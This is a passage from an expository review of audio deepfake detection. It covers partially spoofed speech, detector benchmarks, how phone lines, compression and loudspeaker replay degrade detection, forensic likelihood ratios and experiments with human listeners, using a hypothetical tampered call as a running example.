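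Taking the highest slice score avoids the dilution but increases false alarms. A 20-second recording contains 1,000 slices of 20 milliseconds. If a detector wrongly flags one slice in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will flag 63% of genuine recordings of that length. This is the "any turn" problem with far more chances for a false alarm, although clustered errors would again lower the figure.

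Zhang and colleagues built PartialSpoof from the 2019 ASVspoof recordings to study speech that is only partly fake. Their software found stretches of speech between pauses and replaced some of them with stretches of similar length from fake recordings of the same speaker, or put genuine stretches into fake recordings. It equalised the volume, searched for the best place to join the waveforms and blended them where they overlapped. An example in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021), which introduced the database, replaces 0.46 seconds of genuine speech with 0.53 seconds of fake speech, and another 1.35 seconds with 1.41. The process ignores meaning, so the results are often nonsense, whereas a real forger would choose the words with more care.

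Their detector was trained on labels for whole recordings and for segments of six lengths, from 20 to 640 milliseconds. Its EER was 0.77% for detecting whether a recording contained any fake speech. On the fully fake recordings of the 2019 test, its EER was 0.90%, so training it to detect short fakes did not make it poor at detecting fully fake recordings.

Finding the fake stretch is a separate problem, and the results depend on slice length. A slice counts as fake if any part of it is fake. In the same test recordings, 38% of the 20-millisecond slices count as fake, compared with 71% of the 640-millisecond ones. Long slices give a detector more sound to work with, but more of the genuine speech around the edit is counted as fake.

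Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, tested whether detectors work better when they score whole speech sounds instead of fixed slices. They trained small classifiers on the internal values of a frozen WavLM model. The detector found 69% of fake stretches shorter than a tenth of a second when it scored 20-millisecond slices, but only 21% when it gave each speech sound one score. Averaging within a single vowel can evidently hide a fake, just as averaging over a whole call can.

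Detectors trained on PartialSpoof were also tested on other collections. HAD contains partly fake Chinese speech, and the two parts of LlamaPartialSpoof use newer generators and several ways of joining the pieces. The table gives equal error rates (EERs) for 20-millisecond slices.

| Detector | PartialSpoof | HAD | LlamaPartialSpoof A | LlamaPartialSpoof B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, layer 6 | 9.8% | 56.6% | 41.5% | 41.2% |
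| WavLM, layer 12 | 8.3% | 38.7% | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| WavLM, final layer | 11.1% | 38.6% | 42.4% | 38.6% |
| reCFPRF, a published detector | 9.8% | 14.9% | 41.7% | 40.5% |

Layer 6 was clearly the best on the PartialSpoof development set, with an EER of 1.7%, but it was worse than guessing on HAD. On LlamaPartialSpoof, every detector's result was closer to guessing than to its PartialSpoof result. These drops in performance are much larger than most of those for fully fake speech. Language, generator and editing method all changed at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

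### Joins as evidence

An edit can leave a sudden change in background noise or a slight jump in the waveform where two pieces of audio meet. These marks help a detector find a forgery, but a journalist who cuts a cough out of an interview can leave them too.

Su and colleagues measured the confusion with 500 test cases from 48 speakers. They inserted 0.4 seconds of speech in the same person's voice into a genuine recording, using genuine speech in one version and synthetic speech in the other. They then compared three detectors. One had ordinary training, another had also trained on both kinds of splice, and the third had an extra rule that smoothing a join should not change its scores away from that join.

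| Training | False alarms, unedited speech | False alarms, genuine splice | Misses, synthetic insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9% | 25.6% | 9.0% |
| With spliced examples | 2.4% | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| With spliced examples and the extra rule | 3.2% | 6.4% | 20.5% |

The ordinary detector had about nine times as many false alarms on harmless edits as on unedited speech, so it was reacting to something about the splice. Training on splices removed most of these false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The extra rule made little difference.

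How much the training increased misses depended on the threshold. At a stricter setting, chosen to give 1% false alarms on the development data, the same training reduced the extra false alarms on splices from 8.5 percentage points to 1.1. Misses rose only from 33.9% to 35.0%, which could easily be chance, but they show that a detector at this setting misses about a third of synthetic speech with or without the training.

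The detectors used other evidence besides the joins. When Su and colleagues smoothed each join over 50 milliseconds, the ordinary detector's miss rate fell from 9.0% to 7.2%. They measured misses away from the joins, so something in the synthetic speech itself must have remained detectable. Smoothing may also have added detectable traces.

A swapped turn is in some ways easier to detect than these inserts. It lasts seconds instead of a fraction of a second, and the turn boundaries are already known, so the clerk can cut out Adler's fourth turn and score it separately. In the earlier example, the detector would then score that turn at 0.9, compared with 0.26 for the whole recording. But the joins fall in pauses or next to another person's speech, where a change in the sound is less suspicious. Scoring the other four turns as well would show whether the fourth stands out or the phone line makes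 all five look fake.

### Conversations with one altered speaker

Collections of partly fake speech, such as PartialSpoof, have one speaker per recording. In *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake*, Ahmed, Janeja and Purushotham (2026) distinguish conversations in which someone has altered one speaker, several speakers or the whole conversation. Their collection, MsCADD, covers only the last case. It has 1,148 real two-person conversations from YouTube and 1,682 generated entirely by text-to-speech software. MsCADD includes no voice conversion, and they leave conversations with one altered speaker to future work.

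On this material, RawNet2 detected 84% of the fakes and correctly classified 97% of the real conversations as real. A wav2vec 2.0 detector scored 83% and 98% on the same measures. A third detector, based on spectral features, reportedly scored 93% and 53%, with an overall accuracy of 62%. Those figures conflict, because the accuracy should be about 77% with this mix of real and fake clips.

The test is also easier than it looks. The fakes use only seven synthetic voices, and Ahmed and colleagues divided the clips at random, so the same voices almost certainly appear in both the training and test data. RawNet2 could have learned to recognise those voices. The real clips come from different recordings than the fakes, so a detector could also tell them apart by differences between the recordings.

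SpeakerSleuth's 1,212 swapped dialogues are closer to a tampered call, since only one turn in each is voice-converted. Running a current synthetic-speech detector on every turn would show how often it identifies the converted one, including in cases the speaker embeddings missed. The Behavior-SD dialogues would need to be analyzed separately because they are synthetic throughout.

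## How detectors fare on real recordings and in casework

Benchmark builders know which recordings are fake because they made the fakes themselves. Nobody has that knowledge about a clip already circulating online, or about Ruth Adler's call. Researchers who test detectors on circulated recordings have to determine which are fake some other way, and their method affects the error rates they measure.

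### Suspicious recordings from 2024

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages. The recordings, which people had flagged as possibly fake, came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists, and later anyone, could submit suspicious media.

Seven people labelled the recordings. They searched for original sources and fact-checkers' reports, and checked whether the lips matched the voice in videos. If the sources did not show whether an audio clip was real, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had also flagged it. They dropped anything they could not classify. The team leader rechecked 342 audio items and disagreed with 7.9% of the labels. Only 0.6% of the items changed between real and fake, and the other disagreements involved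 the label "unknown".

The table gives the area under the curve. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the last column, the researchers trained the open-source detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (open source) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 (open source) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
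| P3 (open source, with a pre-trained speech model) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Best commercial detector | – | 0.93 | – |

Without further training, the open-source detectors were nearly useless. P3 labelled every clip fake. Training on similar recordings lowered their equal error rates (EERs) to 15–21%, which suggests that their original training data caused much of the problem.

The commercial detectors came from seven companies that had partnered with TrueMedia.org, and their contracts kept the individual results anonymous. The best of eight audio models was right 89% of the time and caught 84% of the fakes. Judging from its published scores, it flagged about 6% or 7% of genuine recordings as fake.

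The labelling probably makes the commercial detectors look more accurate than they are. If a fake fooled most of them and had no traceable source, the labellers could not mark it as fake, so it was probably left out of the test. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the audio labels are correlated with existing detectors. They do not report how many labels depended on this rule, or how well any detector did on converted speech alone.

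### Commercial detectors since then

There is less later field evidence for voices than for pictures. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political images and videos from social media. They found that detectors from universities and government did poorly, while paid tools did better. They tested no audio detectors.

The largest recent comparison of commercial voice detectors uses fakes made for the test. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes an October 2026 leaderboard run by the company Podonos. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh all work for Neural Defend, the vendor in first place. The test has 4,524 English clips, half genuine speech from public collections and half from about 25 text-to-speech and voice-cloning systems. Podonos checked each fake against its input text, so the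 set seems to contain no voice conversion.

Neural Defend's two detectors each made three errors. The other commercial products were between 71% and 99.6% accurate, while nine of the eleven systems with downloadable weights scored between 48% and 63%. AASIST and RawNet2, trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data, again did no better than guessing.

The way Podonos collects results makes the top scores hard to interpret. It ran three of the commercial products itself, and they scored 98%, 84% and 71%. All the others scored at least 88%. For new entries, the vendor runs its own detector and sends in the answers, so nobody outside the company checks that customers get the same system. Since October 2026, vendors have also seen their results before deciding whether to publish them, so a vendor with a poor result can keep it private.

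A detector trained on a generator's speech can also fail when someone retrains that generator. King describes research in which some detectors missed speech from generators included in their training data after almost trivial changes to those generators. He judges that a typical computer science undergraduate could make such changes. A fixed leaderboard does not test for this unless its organisers add newly trained versions of the generators.

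### What a phone call does to the evidence

A narrowband phone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so it removes the high frequencies where vocoders often leave errors, along with some detail that helps distinguish speakers. Compression then discards more detail. Podonos has prepared versions of its clips that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls, but as of late October 2026 it had published no results for them.

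*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) measured similar effects on detectors from competing research teams. The Digital Safety Research Institute of UL Research Institutes sponsored the project. The genuine speech came from 21 sources, including phone calls, podcasts and old radio, and the fakes came from 13 text-to-speech models. Teams submitted their software without seeing the recordings. The table below gives the share of fakes that the winning entry caught, calculated from its published balanced accuracy.

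| Treatment of the fakes | Share caught |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Phone-style compression | 49% |
| Opus compression, common in internet calls | 45% |
| Added random noise | 47% |
| Car noise | 42% |
| Room echo | 58% |
| Playback through a loudspeaker | 32% |
| Car noise, echo and loudspeaker playback | 24% |

The entry passed 92% to 95% of genuine recordings throughout. But Trapeznikov and colleagues altered only the fakes, so these results do not show how the same treatments would affect the false-alarm rate.

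The untreated genuine recordings give some idea of how often detectors raise false alarms. The winner passed about 99% of the recordings in one collection of unscripted phone calls, while another leading entry passed only about 64%. But the winner flagged more than half of the genuine recordings in an Arabic speech collection. A detector with an average false-alarm rate of 5% could still reject most speakers of a particular language.

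Background music can also make fakes harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues found that the detectors they had trained further were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, with a miss rate about 26% higher. Other background noise lowered accuracy by about 8%. The researchers note that people who make deepfakes often add music.

### Conference calls

Internet calling services suppress noise, cancel echo and repair lost data, and the companies that run them rarely publish the details. Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, cite a $499,000 fraud in 2025 in which criminals targeted an executive with an AI imitation of a chief executive in a Zoom meeting. To test detectors under these conditions, they sent genuine and fake speech through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other services and recorded it at the other end. The fakes came from seven text-to-speech systems and three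 voice converters.

One open-source design, which combines a pre-trained speech model with AASIST, was trained on different collections. When trained on the study's own original files, it had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.4% on such files and 13.8% on transmitted ones, where the rate ranged from 6.8% to 20.4% depending on the service.

Testing on an unfamiliar collection reduced accuracy much more than transmission did. Versions trained on eight existing collections had equal error rates of 30% to 51% on speech that had not been sent through a call. One of those collections consists of fakes gathered from online platforms, so training on real-world data does not guarantee good results on other recordings.

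Training on transmitted speech reduced the error after transmission from 13.8% to 8.4%. Xue and colleagues reduced it further, to 6.8%, by training on pairs of original and transmitted recordings. They averaged the detector's internal values over each speech sound and penalised differences between the two versions. Transmission changes these averages less than it changes the values for individual slices. Averaging may make very short edits harder to detect, since Su and colleagues found that it could hide a fake within a single sound.

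### Replay through a loudspeaker

An impostor who cannot feed converted speech directly into a phone can play it from a loudspeaker beside the microphone. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on fakes replayed through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. All the detectors were open source, and all the fakes came from text-to-speech. Three of the researchers work at Resemble AI, which sells speech generation and detection, and a Romanian research project and Wrocław University of Science and Technology funded part of the work.

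The best detector tested had an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the replayed ones. At a fixed threshold, it still accepted about 98% of genuine speech after replay, but the share of fakes it caught fell from 82–100%, depending on the generator, to 41–66%. The loudspeaker and room seem to have removed or masked the traces of synthesis without making genuine speech look fake.

Müller and colleagues then trained the detector on speech altered to imitate those rooms and devices. The EER on replayed speech fell to 11%. It would probably be higher on other set-ups, because they took the acoustic measurements for training from the same set-ups they used in the test.

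Adding noise 15 to 40 decibels quieter than the speech changed their detector's accuracy by at most about three percentage points for any generator, but noise in the same range cut the SAFE challenge winner's detection rate from 79% to 47%. The two detectors were trained differently, so a company cannot tell from either result whether its own detector will tolerate a noisy line.

### Short and distorted turns in a speaker comparison

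Replay or compression can help a fake evade a synthetic-speech detector by hiding traces of machine generation. It can also make two genuine recordings of one person look less alike when their speaker embeddings are compared. Baali and colleagues' results, described earlier, show how far noise, echo and a distant microphone can raise the error rate.

Speaker comparison is less accurate on very short turns. In *Beyond Short Segments*, the combination of WavLM and ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of about 18% on one-second clips and 2.4% with three seconds of speech. The clerk at Adler's company could join several short turns before comparing them with a reference, but only if there is good reason to think they come from one person. Otherwise, joining them could hide the swapped turn. Short clips also limit some synthetic-speech detectors. In the Podonos test, Reality Defender's product declined every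 clip shorter than 1.5 seconds.

Distortion is still a problem for newer speaker encoders. *ReDimNet2+* reports higher error rates on speech with compression and similar distortions than on clean speech, even after further training. It recommends more work with real telephone recordings and on calibrating scores for poor channels.

Testing each problem separately may also miss bad combinations. Kamel and colleagues compared the EER for emotional speech in noise with the EER predicted by adding the separate effects of emotion and noise. For encoders trained on labelled speakers, the actual EER averaged only 0.9 percentage points above the prediction, but individual combinations ranged from 5.9 points below to 13.9 points above. A frightened caller in a noisy car could therefore be much harder to verify than one would expect from separate tests.

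### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a company screens 10,000 conversations and one in 100 contains a swapped turn. Its check catches 38% of swaps and wrongly flags 8% of clean conversations, about the rates of the pairwise WavLM check in SpeakerSleuth. The check flags 38 of the 100 swapped conversations and 792 of the 9,900 clean ones, so 38 of its 830 alarms, or 4.6%, are correct.

In general, if a share $p$ of conversations contains a swap, the share of correct alarms is

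$$\frac{0.38\,p}{0.38\,p+0.08\,(1-p)}$$

The initial probability of a swap, $p$, is higher when a recording is already under suspicion, for example because Adler denies approving the payment or the bank account belongs to a stranger. The table shows how the same check performs as $p$ rises.

| Initial probability of a swap | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
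| 10% | 35% | 7% |
| 20% | 54% | 14% |
| 50% | 83% | 40% |

At 50%, an alarm is useful evidence, but a pass leaves a 40% chance that the conversation contains a swap, so the clerk should not rely on a pass to rule one out.

This calculation requires the reason for suspicion to be independent of the check's result. If the clerk became suspicious because the fourth turn sounded odd, the check may respond to the same oddness, and counting both would exaggerate the evidence. Suspicion based on an unusual payment request avoids this problem. The error rates must also apply to the recording being checked, and it is doubtful that rates measured on SpeakerSleuth's clean studio dialogues apply to a mobile call.

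The share of a synthetic-speech detector's alarms that are correct also depends on how common fakes are. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, 89% of the best commercial detector's alarms were correct, because people had already picked out suspicious recordings and more than a third were fake. If one recording in 100 were fake and the error rates stayed the same, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. For routine screening, a company gains more from a very low false-alarm rate than from catching a few more fakes.

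### Likelihood ratios in forensic casework

A forensic voice examiner compares a questioned recording with one known to come from a particular person. The result is usually a likelihood ratio, whose logarithm appeared in the earlier discussion of calibration. A ratio of 30 means that the evidence is 30 times as probable if the same person spoke in both recordings as if different people did. The odds of a match are not necessarily 30 to 1, because they also depend on the other evidence in the case, which is for the court to weigh.

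This ratio leaves out the possibility that the speech is synthetic. Suppose that, before anyone compares the voices, investigators think there is a 50% chance that Adler made the call, a 40% chance that another person spoke naturally and a 10% chance that someone used a clone of her voice. The comparison gives a ratio of 30. If a good clone is as likely as Adler to produce that result, the probabilities become about 82% for Adler, 2% for the other natural speaker and 16% for the clone. The comparison makes both Adler and the clone more likely but cannot distinguish between them.

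*Same Speaker, Not Human* describes how this can happen in practice. The study gave a practising Czech examiner 20 four-sentence recordings of four public figures. The examiner used their normal method, which combines listening, measurements such as pitch, and a likelihood ratio from software that compares embeddings. They knew that some recordings were synthetic and were told to consider that possibility.

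| Recordings | Likelihood ratios | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Four made with YourTTS | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 of 4 |
| Four made with ElevenLabs v1 | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 of 4 |

The four genuine recordings had ratios from 3.1 to 388, so three of the four ElevenLabs clones fell within that range. The examiner flagged one of those three but missed the other two.

In other recordings, the researchers replaced only one of the four sentences with a synthetic copy. The examiner did not flag three of the four recordings that used ElevenLabs for the copy. A single ratio for the whole recording can stay high because most of the speech is genuine. Comparing each sentence separately would avoid this, but would leave less speech for each comparison.

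### What the guidance covers

In its guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes tells examiners to compare voices using likelihood ratios. According to *Same Speaker, Not Human*, neither this guideline nor the comparison methods it reviews include an equivalent procedure for deciding whether speech is synthetic. The Czech examiner's routine work includes no separate test for synthetic speech. The researchers knew of no established forensic procedure for combining and reporting evidence about who is speaking and whether the speech is synthetic.

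Some researchers recommend that examiners use a detector's score only after someone has validated and calibrated the detector under conditions like those of the case. Otherwise, they say, the examiner should report the recording's origin as inconclusive. This isn't an official rule, but it follows from the results on phone lines and replay, since a court can learn little from an error rate on clean files about how a detector performs on a compressed voicemail.

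Validation would need genuine and fake recordings that have passed through a similar microphone, phone service and file format. For a case like Adler's, the fakes should include converted speech, because none of the fakes in the examiner study, the SAFE challenge or the replay tests came from voice conversion.

According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, the comparison with clones of the same person, described earlier, can also use features of individual speech sounds that examiners already work with. This helps in casework because others can inspect the evidence instead of relying on one unexplained score.

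### When methods disagree about one recording

The evidence conflicted for one of the two ElevenLabs clones that the Czech examiner missed. Its average pitch was about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the reference recording, but its likelihood ratio of 32.7 supported the same speaker. The pitch difference did not prove that the recording was fake, because a person's pitch can also rise with excitement or effort. The examiner did raise the possibility of synthesis for the clone with a ratio of 4.6, even though that ratio weakly supported the same speaker.

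The researchers knew the truth about both recordings because they had made them. In a real dispute, the same conflict might remain unresolved. A majority vote among tools would not settle it, because several detectors with similar training can make the same mistake, and a speaker comparison measures how similar two voices are, not whether a recording was converted.

A correct result on the audio can also mislead people about the recording as a whole. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a 2018 video in which Jordan Peele imitates Barack Obama. AI altered the picture, but Peele supplied the voice. A synthetic-speech detector would be right to label the soundtrack as human speech, even though Obama did not say the words and the video is fake.

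Cases like these show that an error is possible, but not how common it is. The examiner missed two of four ElevenLabs clones. Even if those four were a random sample of such clones, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

Disputed recordings in courts and news reports are even harder to generalise from. They attract attention because someone contests them, while the thousands of recordings that a detector handles correctly go unnoticed. A fake that convinces everyone may never become a case. In some disputes a confession or an original file reveals the truth, but in others the only evidence is another detector's verdict, which is not an independent check.

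## Experiments with human listeners

The first person to judge a suspicious call is usually someone who listened to it. A listener who is good at recognising speakers may still be bad at recognising synthetic speech.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, ran two listening experiments with ElevenLabs clones of 220 people. In the first, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of genuine pairs, 83% of pairs with one clone, and 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices. In the second, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly judged 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

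### Matching two recordings

Listeners did less well in the largest experiment on matching voices, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), which collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 people on 9,800 pairs of recordings. Tang and Groh chose 100 American public figures and took one reference recording of each from interviews and podcasts. Listeners heard the reference, a beep and a second recording, then said whether both recordings came from the same speaker. When the speakers differed, they always shared a gender, age bracket and broad accent group.

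| Second recording | "Same" responses | Pairs that most listeners called "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the reference recording | 91% | 0% |
| Same speaker, different recording | 69% | 17% |
| Clone of the same speaker | 59% | 26% |
| Different speaker | 26% | 88% |
| Clone of a different speaker | 27% | 81% |

The first two rows probably explain most of the disagreement with Barrington and colleagues. Their speakers recorded all their clips through the same web application, whereas Tang and Groh's second recording often came from another interview, with a different microphone and mood. *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines* (2020) found a similar effect of speaking style. Native listeners had an equal error rate (EER) of 7% when both clips were read aloud, 15% when both were conversation, and 21% with one of each. A recorded speech by Adler is therefore a poor reference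 for judging how she sounds on the phone.

Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 50% chance that someone replaced Adler's fourth turn with a stranger's voice, and asks a colleague to compare it with an older recording of her. At Tang and Groh's rates, the colleague's answer is modest evidence, since "different" raises the probability of a swap to 71% and "same" lowers it to 27%. If the suspected replacement is a clone of Adler's voice, the answer is almost no evidence, because "different" raises a 50% probability only to 57% and "same" lowers it only to 46%.

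Asking more colleagues helps only up to a point. Each pair taken from two different real recordings had about 40 judgements, and the majority still called 17% of the same-speaker pairs "different". Some recordings of a person do not sound like that person to strangers. Comparing the fourth turn with Adler's other turns would probably work better, since listeners wrongly answered "different" for only 9.5% of pairs from a single recording. However, Tang and Groh did not test different speakers within one recording, and shared background sound could make a swapped turn seem to belong.

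They also mixed cloned voices in varying proportions. Listeners answered "same" 24% of the time when the mixture contained at most a tenth of the reference speaker's voice, 37% when it contained about half, and 55% for the reference speaker's clone alone. A partial likeness can therefore convince some listeners, and there is no obvious proportion at which the mixture becomes a different person's voice.

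All these clones came from Cartesia Sonic 3, a text-to-speech system. A converted voice might convince fewer people than a clone if the impostor had the wrong accent, and more if they had the right one. In the Voice Conversion Challenges, contests between converter developers, 267 listeners in 2018 and 274 in 2020 rated how much converted speech sounded like the same speaker as another recording. But the tests covered only 12 speakers in 2018 and 8 in 2020, and they were meant to compare converters, not measure how well listeners could catch an impostor.

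### Listeners compared with speaker encoders

Tang and Groh also measured how closely eleven speech models agree with people. For each pair, they compared the cosine similarity of the embeddings with the share of listeners who answered "same". No model can predict this share perfectly, because a different group of listeners would have given slightly different answers. To estimate the limit, they repeatedly split the listeners into two random halves and compared the halves' answers. After correcting for the smaller groups, they found that at most 70.5% of the variation was predictable. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's scores and the listeners' answers, the model's share of the explainable variation is

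$$\frac{r^2}{0.705}$$

The best model, an encoder called resemblyzer, had a correlation of 0.656, which gives 61%. The table shows six of the eleven models. In the last column, "same" is the correct answer for a clone and its source.

| Model | Share of explainable variation | EER, real recordings | EER, pairs with a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| resemblyzer | 61% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 59% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
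| TitaNet | 58% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| WeSpeaker | 56% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| WavLM, without speaker training | 37% | 26.5% | 33.8% |
| Whisper | 7% | 37.5% | 43.1% |

Resemblyzer makes over seven times as many errors as ECAPA-TDNN on real recordings, yet its scores match listeners' judgments at least as well. (The small difference between the top three could be chance.) This is possible because listeners make errors too. If most listeners hear two interviews with the same actor as two different people, an encoder that correctly gives the pair a high similarity will agree with them less than one that makes the same mistake. Agreement with listeners is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, and a low EER does not show that an encoder's scores match human judgments.

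Low error rates in the last column are bad for a bank, because that column counts accepting a clone as correct. When Tang and Groh pooled real and cloned pairs, ECAPA-TDNN's EER was 3.1%. At that threshold it rejected about 28 of the 900 same-speaker pairs, 400 of which were clones. Even if all 28 were clones, it accepted at least 93% of the clones as the people they imitate.

### Using human judgements to flag clones

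Tang and Groh propose that a model trained to match human judgments of voices could flag clones that speaker verification accepts but listeners would reject. They did not test this, but their data allow a rough estimate of how well it could work.

A model that always reproduced the listeners' majority verdict would flag 26% of the clone pairs and 17% of the genuine pairs. Another 16% of clone pairs had tied votes, compared with 2% of genuine pairs, mostly because each clone pair had only about ten judgements.

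A model that predicted the exact share of "same" answers could use any threshold, so a fairer test is to ask how far apart the two groups lie. Their means are 0.69 for genuine pairs and 0.59 for clones. The raw standard deviations, 0.19 and 0.23, include chance variation from the limited number of judgements. Multiplying each by the square root of Tang and Groh's reliability estimate removes it:

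$$0.19\sqrt{0.87}\approx0.18,\qquad 0.23\sqrt{0.58}\approx0.18$$

If clones and genuine recordings each follow a bell curve, a perfect model of human hearing would separate them with an equal error rate (EER) of about 39%. With the threshold set to reject 5% of genuine callers, it would catch about 14% of clones.

That is a small gain for a bank that already rejects some honest customers, and a real model would do worse than a perfect one. Tang and Groh fitted the relation between similarity and listeners' answers on real recordings, and found that it predicted too many "same" answers for synthetic pairs with high similarity. This supports their premise that people hear differences the encoders miss, but it also means a model trained only on judgements of real speech would miss some of those differences. The clones that remained undetected would be the ones that sound most like the customer.

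### Noticing a change during a call

Listeners in matching experiments know that they should attend to the voice, but people on a phone call are usually thinking about what the other person wants. *Change deafness* (Jarrett, 2011) describes experiments in which Kimberly Fenn and colleagues interviewed people by phone, supposedly about memories of smells. After the third of twelve questions, a different woman took over without warning. Only 1 of 16 people noticed in one experiment and 1 of 24 in another, even when a supervisor asked them directly afterwards.

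Nine of 12 people noticed the change of voice when the researchers warned them it might happen, and 11 of 12 noticed without a warning when a man replaced the woman. The groups were small and all the voices were human, but the effect of attention is too large to dismiss. If the clerk noticed nothing odd during Adler's call, that is very weak evidence against a change of voice. Listening to the recording again specifically for a change is a much better test. SpeakerSleuth's annotators listened this way when they discarded inaudible swaps.

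The experiment that came closest to testing whether listeners can find an altered stretch of speech used synthetic inserts rather than voice-converted turns. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) gave 47 listeners 20 clips from LlamaPartialSpoof, with quiet environmental noise added. Five clips were genuine, five were fully synthetic and ten were mixed. Listeners could replay each clip and mark any moment or stretch that sounded artificial.

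| Speech | Share marked as artificial |
|---|---|
| Genuine clips | 3.6% |
| Fully synthetic clips | 8.3% |
| Genuine parts of mixed clips | 11.4% |
| Synthetic parts of mixed clips | 29.3% |

Listeners marked far more of the synthetic speech when genuine speech surrounded it, and Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest this was because they could compare it with the genuine parts. Listeners also marked three times as much of the genuine speech in mixed clips as in wholly genuine ones. The splices seem to have made them more suspicious without making their marks much more accurate, since synthetic speech was 2.6 times as likely as genuine speech to be marked in the mixed clips and 2.3 times as likely across the unmixed ones.

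The 8.3% probably understates how often listeners suspected a fully synthetic clip. A listener who distrusted the whole voice might have marked only one moment, and the scoring would then count nearly all of the clip as missed. Listeners also rated the fully synthetic voices as more mechanical than the genuine ones. A vague feeling that Adler sounds wrong may therefore be worth following up, even if the clerk cannot point to a particular word.

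### Recognising synthetic speech

Most of the earlier studies reviewed in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* found that people correctly classify about 72% or 73% of recordings as real or fake. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 online listening game with newer fakes. In the new version, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements on real speech and on fakes from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems.

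Listeners' accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. At the newer rates, if one call in 100 were fake, only about 2% of the calls that listeners labelled fake would be fake. Müller and Choong attribute the drop in accuracy on real speech to growing distrust of recorded speech in general. The recordings may also have contributed, since the real speech in the 2026 game included internet clips and home recordings from ASVspoof 5.

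Whether people judge a real voice to be human also depends on the other voices they hear with it. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, mixed the same 40 human recordings with either generic AI voices or clones of real people. Listeners labelled 81% of the human recordings as human when the others were generic AI voices, but only 62% when the others were clones. They labelled 58% of the clones as human, so they could barely tell clones from real voices. A listener who has recently heard good clones may therefore start to doubt real callers.

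Müller and Choong's game is one of the few large listening experiments to include converted speech, from systems such as RVC and OpenVoice V2. People were least accurate on commercial text-to-speech (61.3%), followed by systems that generate speech token by token (65.9%), so their accuracy on voice conversion must have been at least 65.9%. The researchers' detector identified at least 90% of the converted fakes and was 94.5% accurate overall. The game showed people more of the fakes that had fooled others, so the human figures are not simple averages over the systems.

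The game revealed the answer after each clip, and practice helped a little. Accuracy rose from 67% in people's first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15, then levelled off after about 20. Some of this rise may come from weaker players giving up. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people could detect fake faces and fake voices better than chance, but that ability with one did not carry over to the other.

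Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% on scripted clips and 77% on unscripted ones, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. The advice suits text-to-speech better than voice conversion, because in voice conversion a real person produces the hesitations. Even then, the content of the answers could expose the impostor.

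### Familiar voices

Adler's colleagues know her voice, while most listeners in these experiments judged strangers' voices. Research that Tang and Groh review suggests that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two people. But the same tolerance for variation in a familiar voice could lead Adler's colleagues to attribute a clone's small errors to something like a cold.

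CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports preliminary findings from 120 participants that familiarity with a voice may make people worse at detecting a deepfake of it. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* gives some reason to expect the opposite. In that study, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or about the same, whereas 47 strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Friends evidently notice some of a clone's flaws, but the study measured impressions, and a listener can dislike how a friend sounds without suspecting that the voice is cloned.

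Tang and Groh asked listeners to name the reference speaker from four options or answer "I don't know", and counted a correct name as familiarity. Listeners named the speaker correctly in about 22% of judgements. Anyone who guessed a name would have been right a quarter of the time, so some listeners counted as familiar probably did not know the voice.

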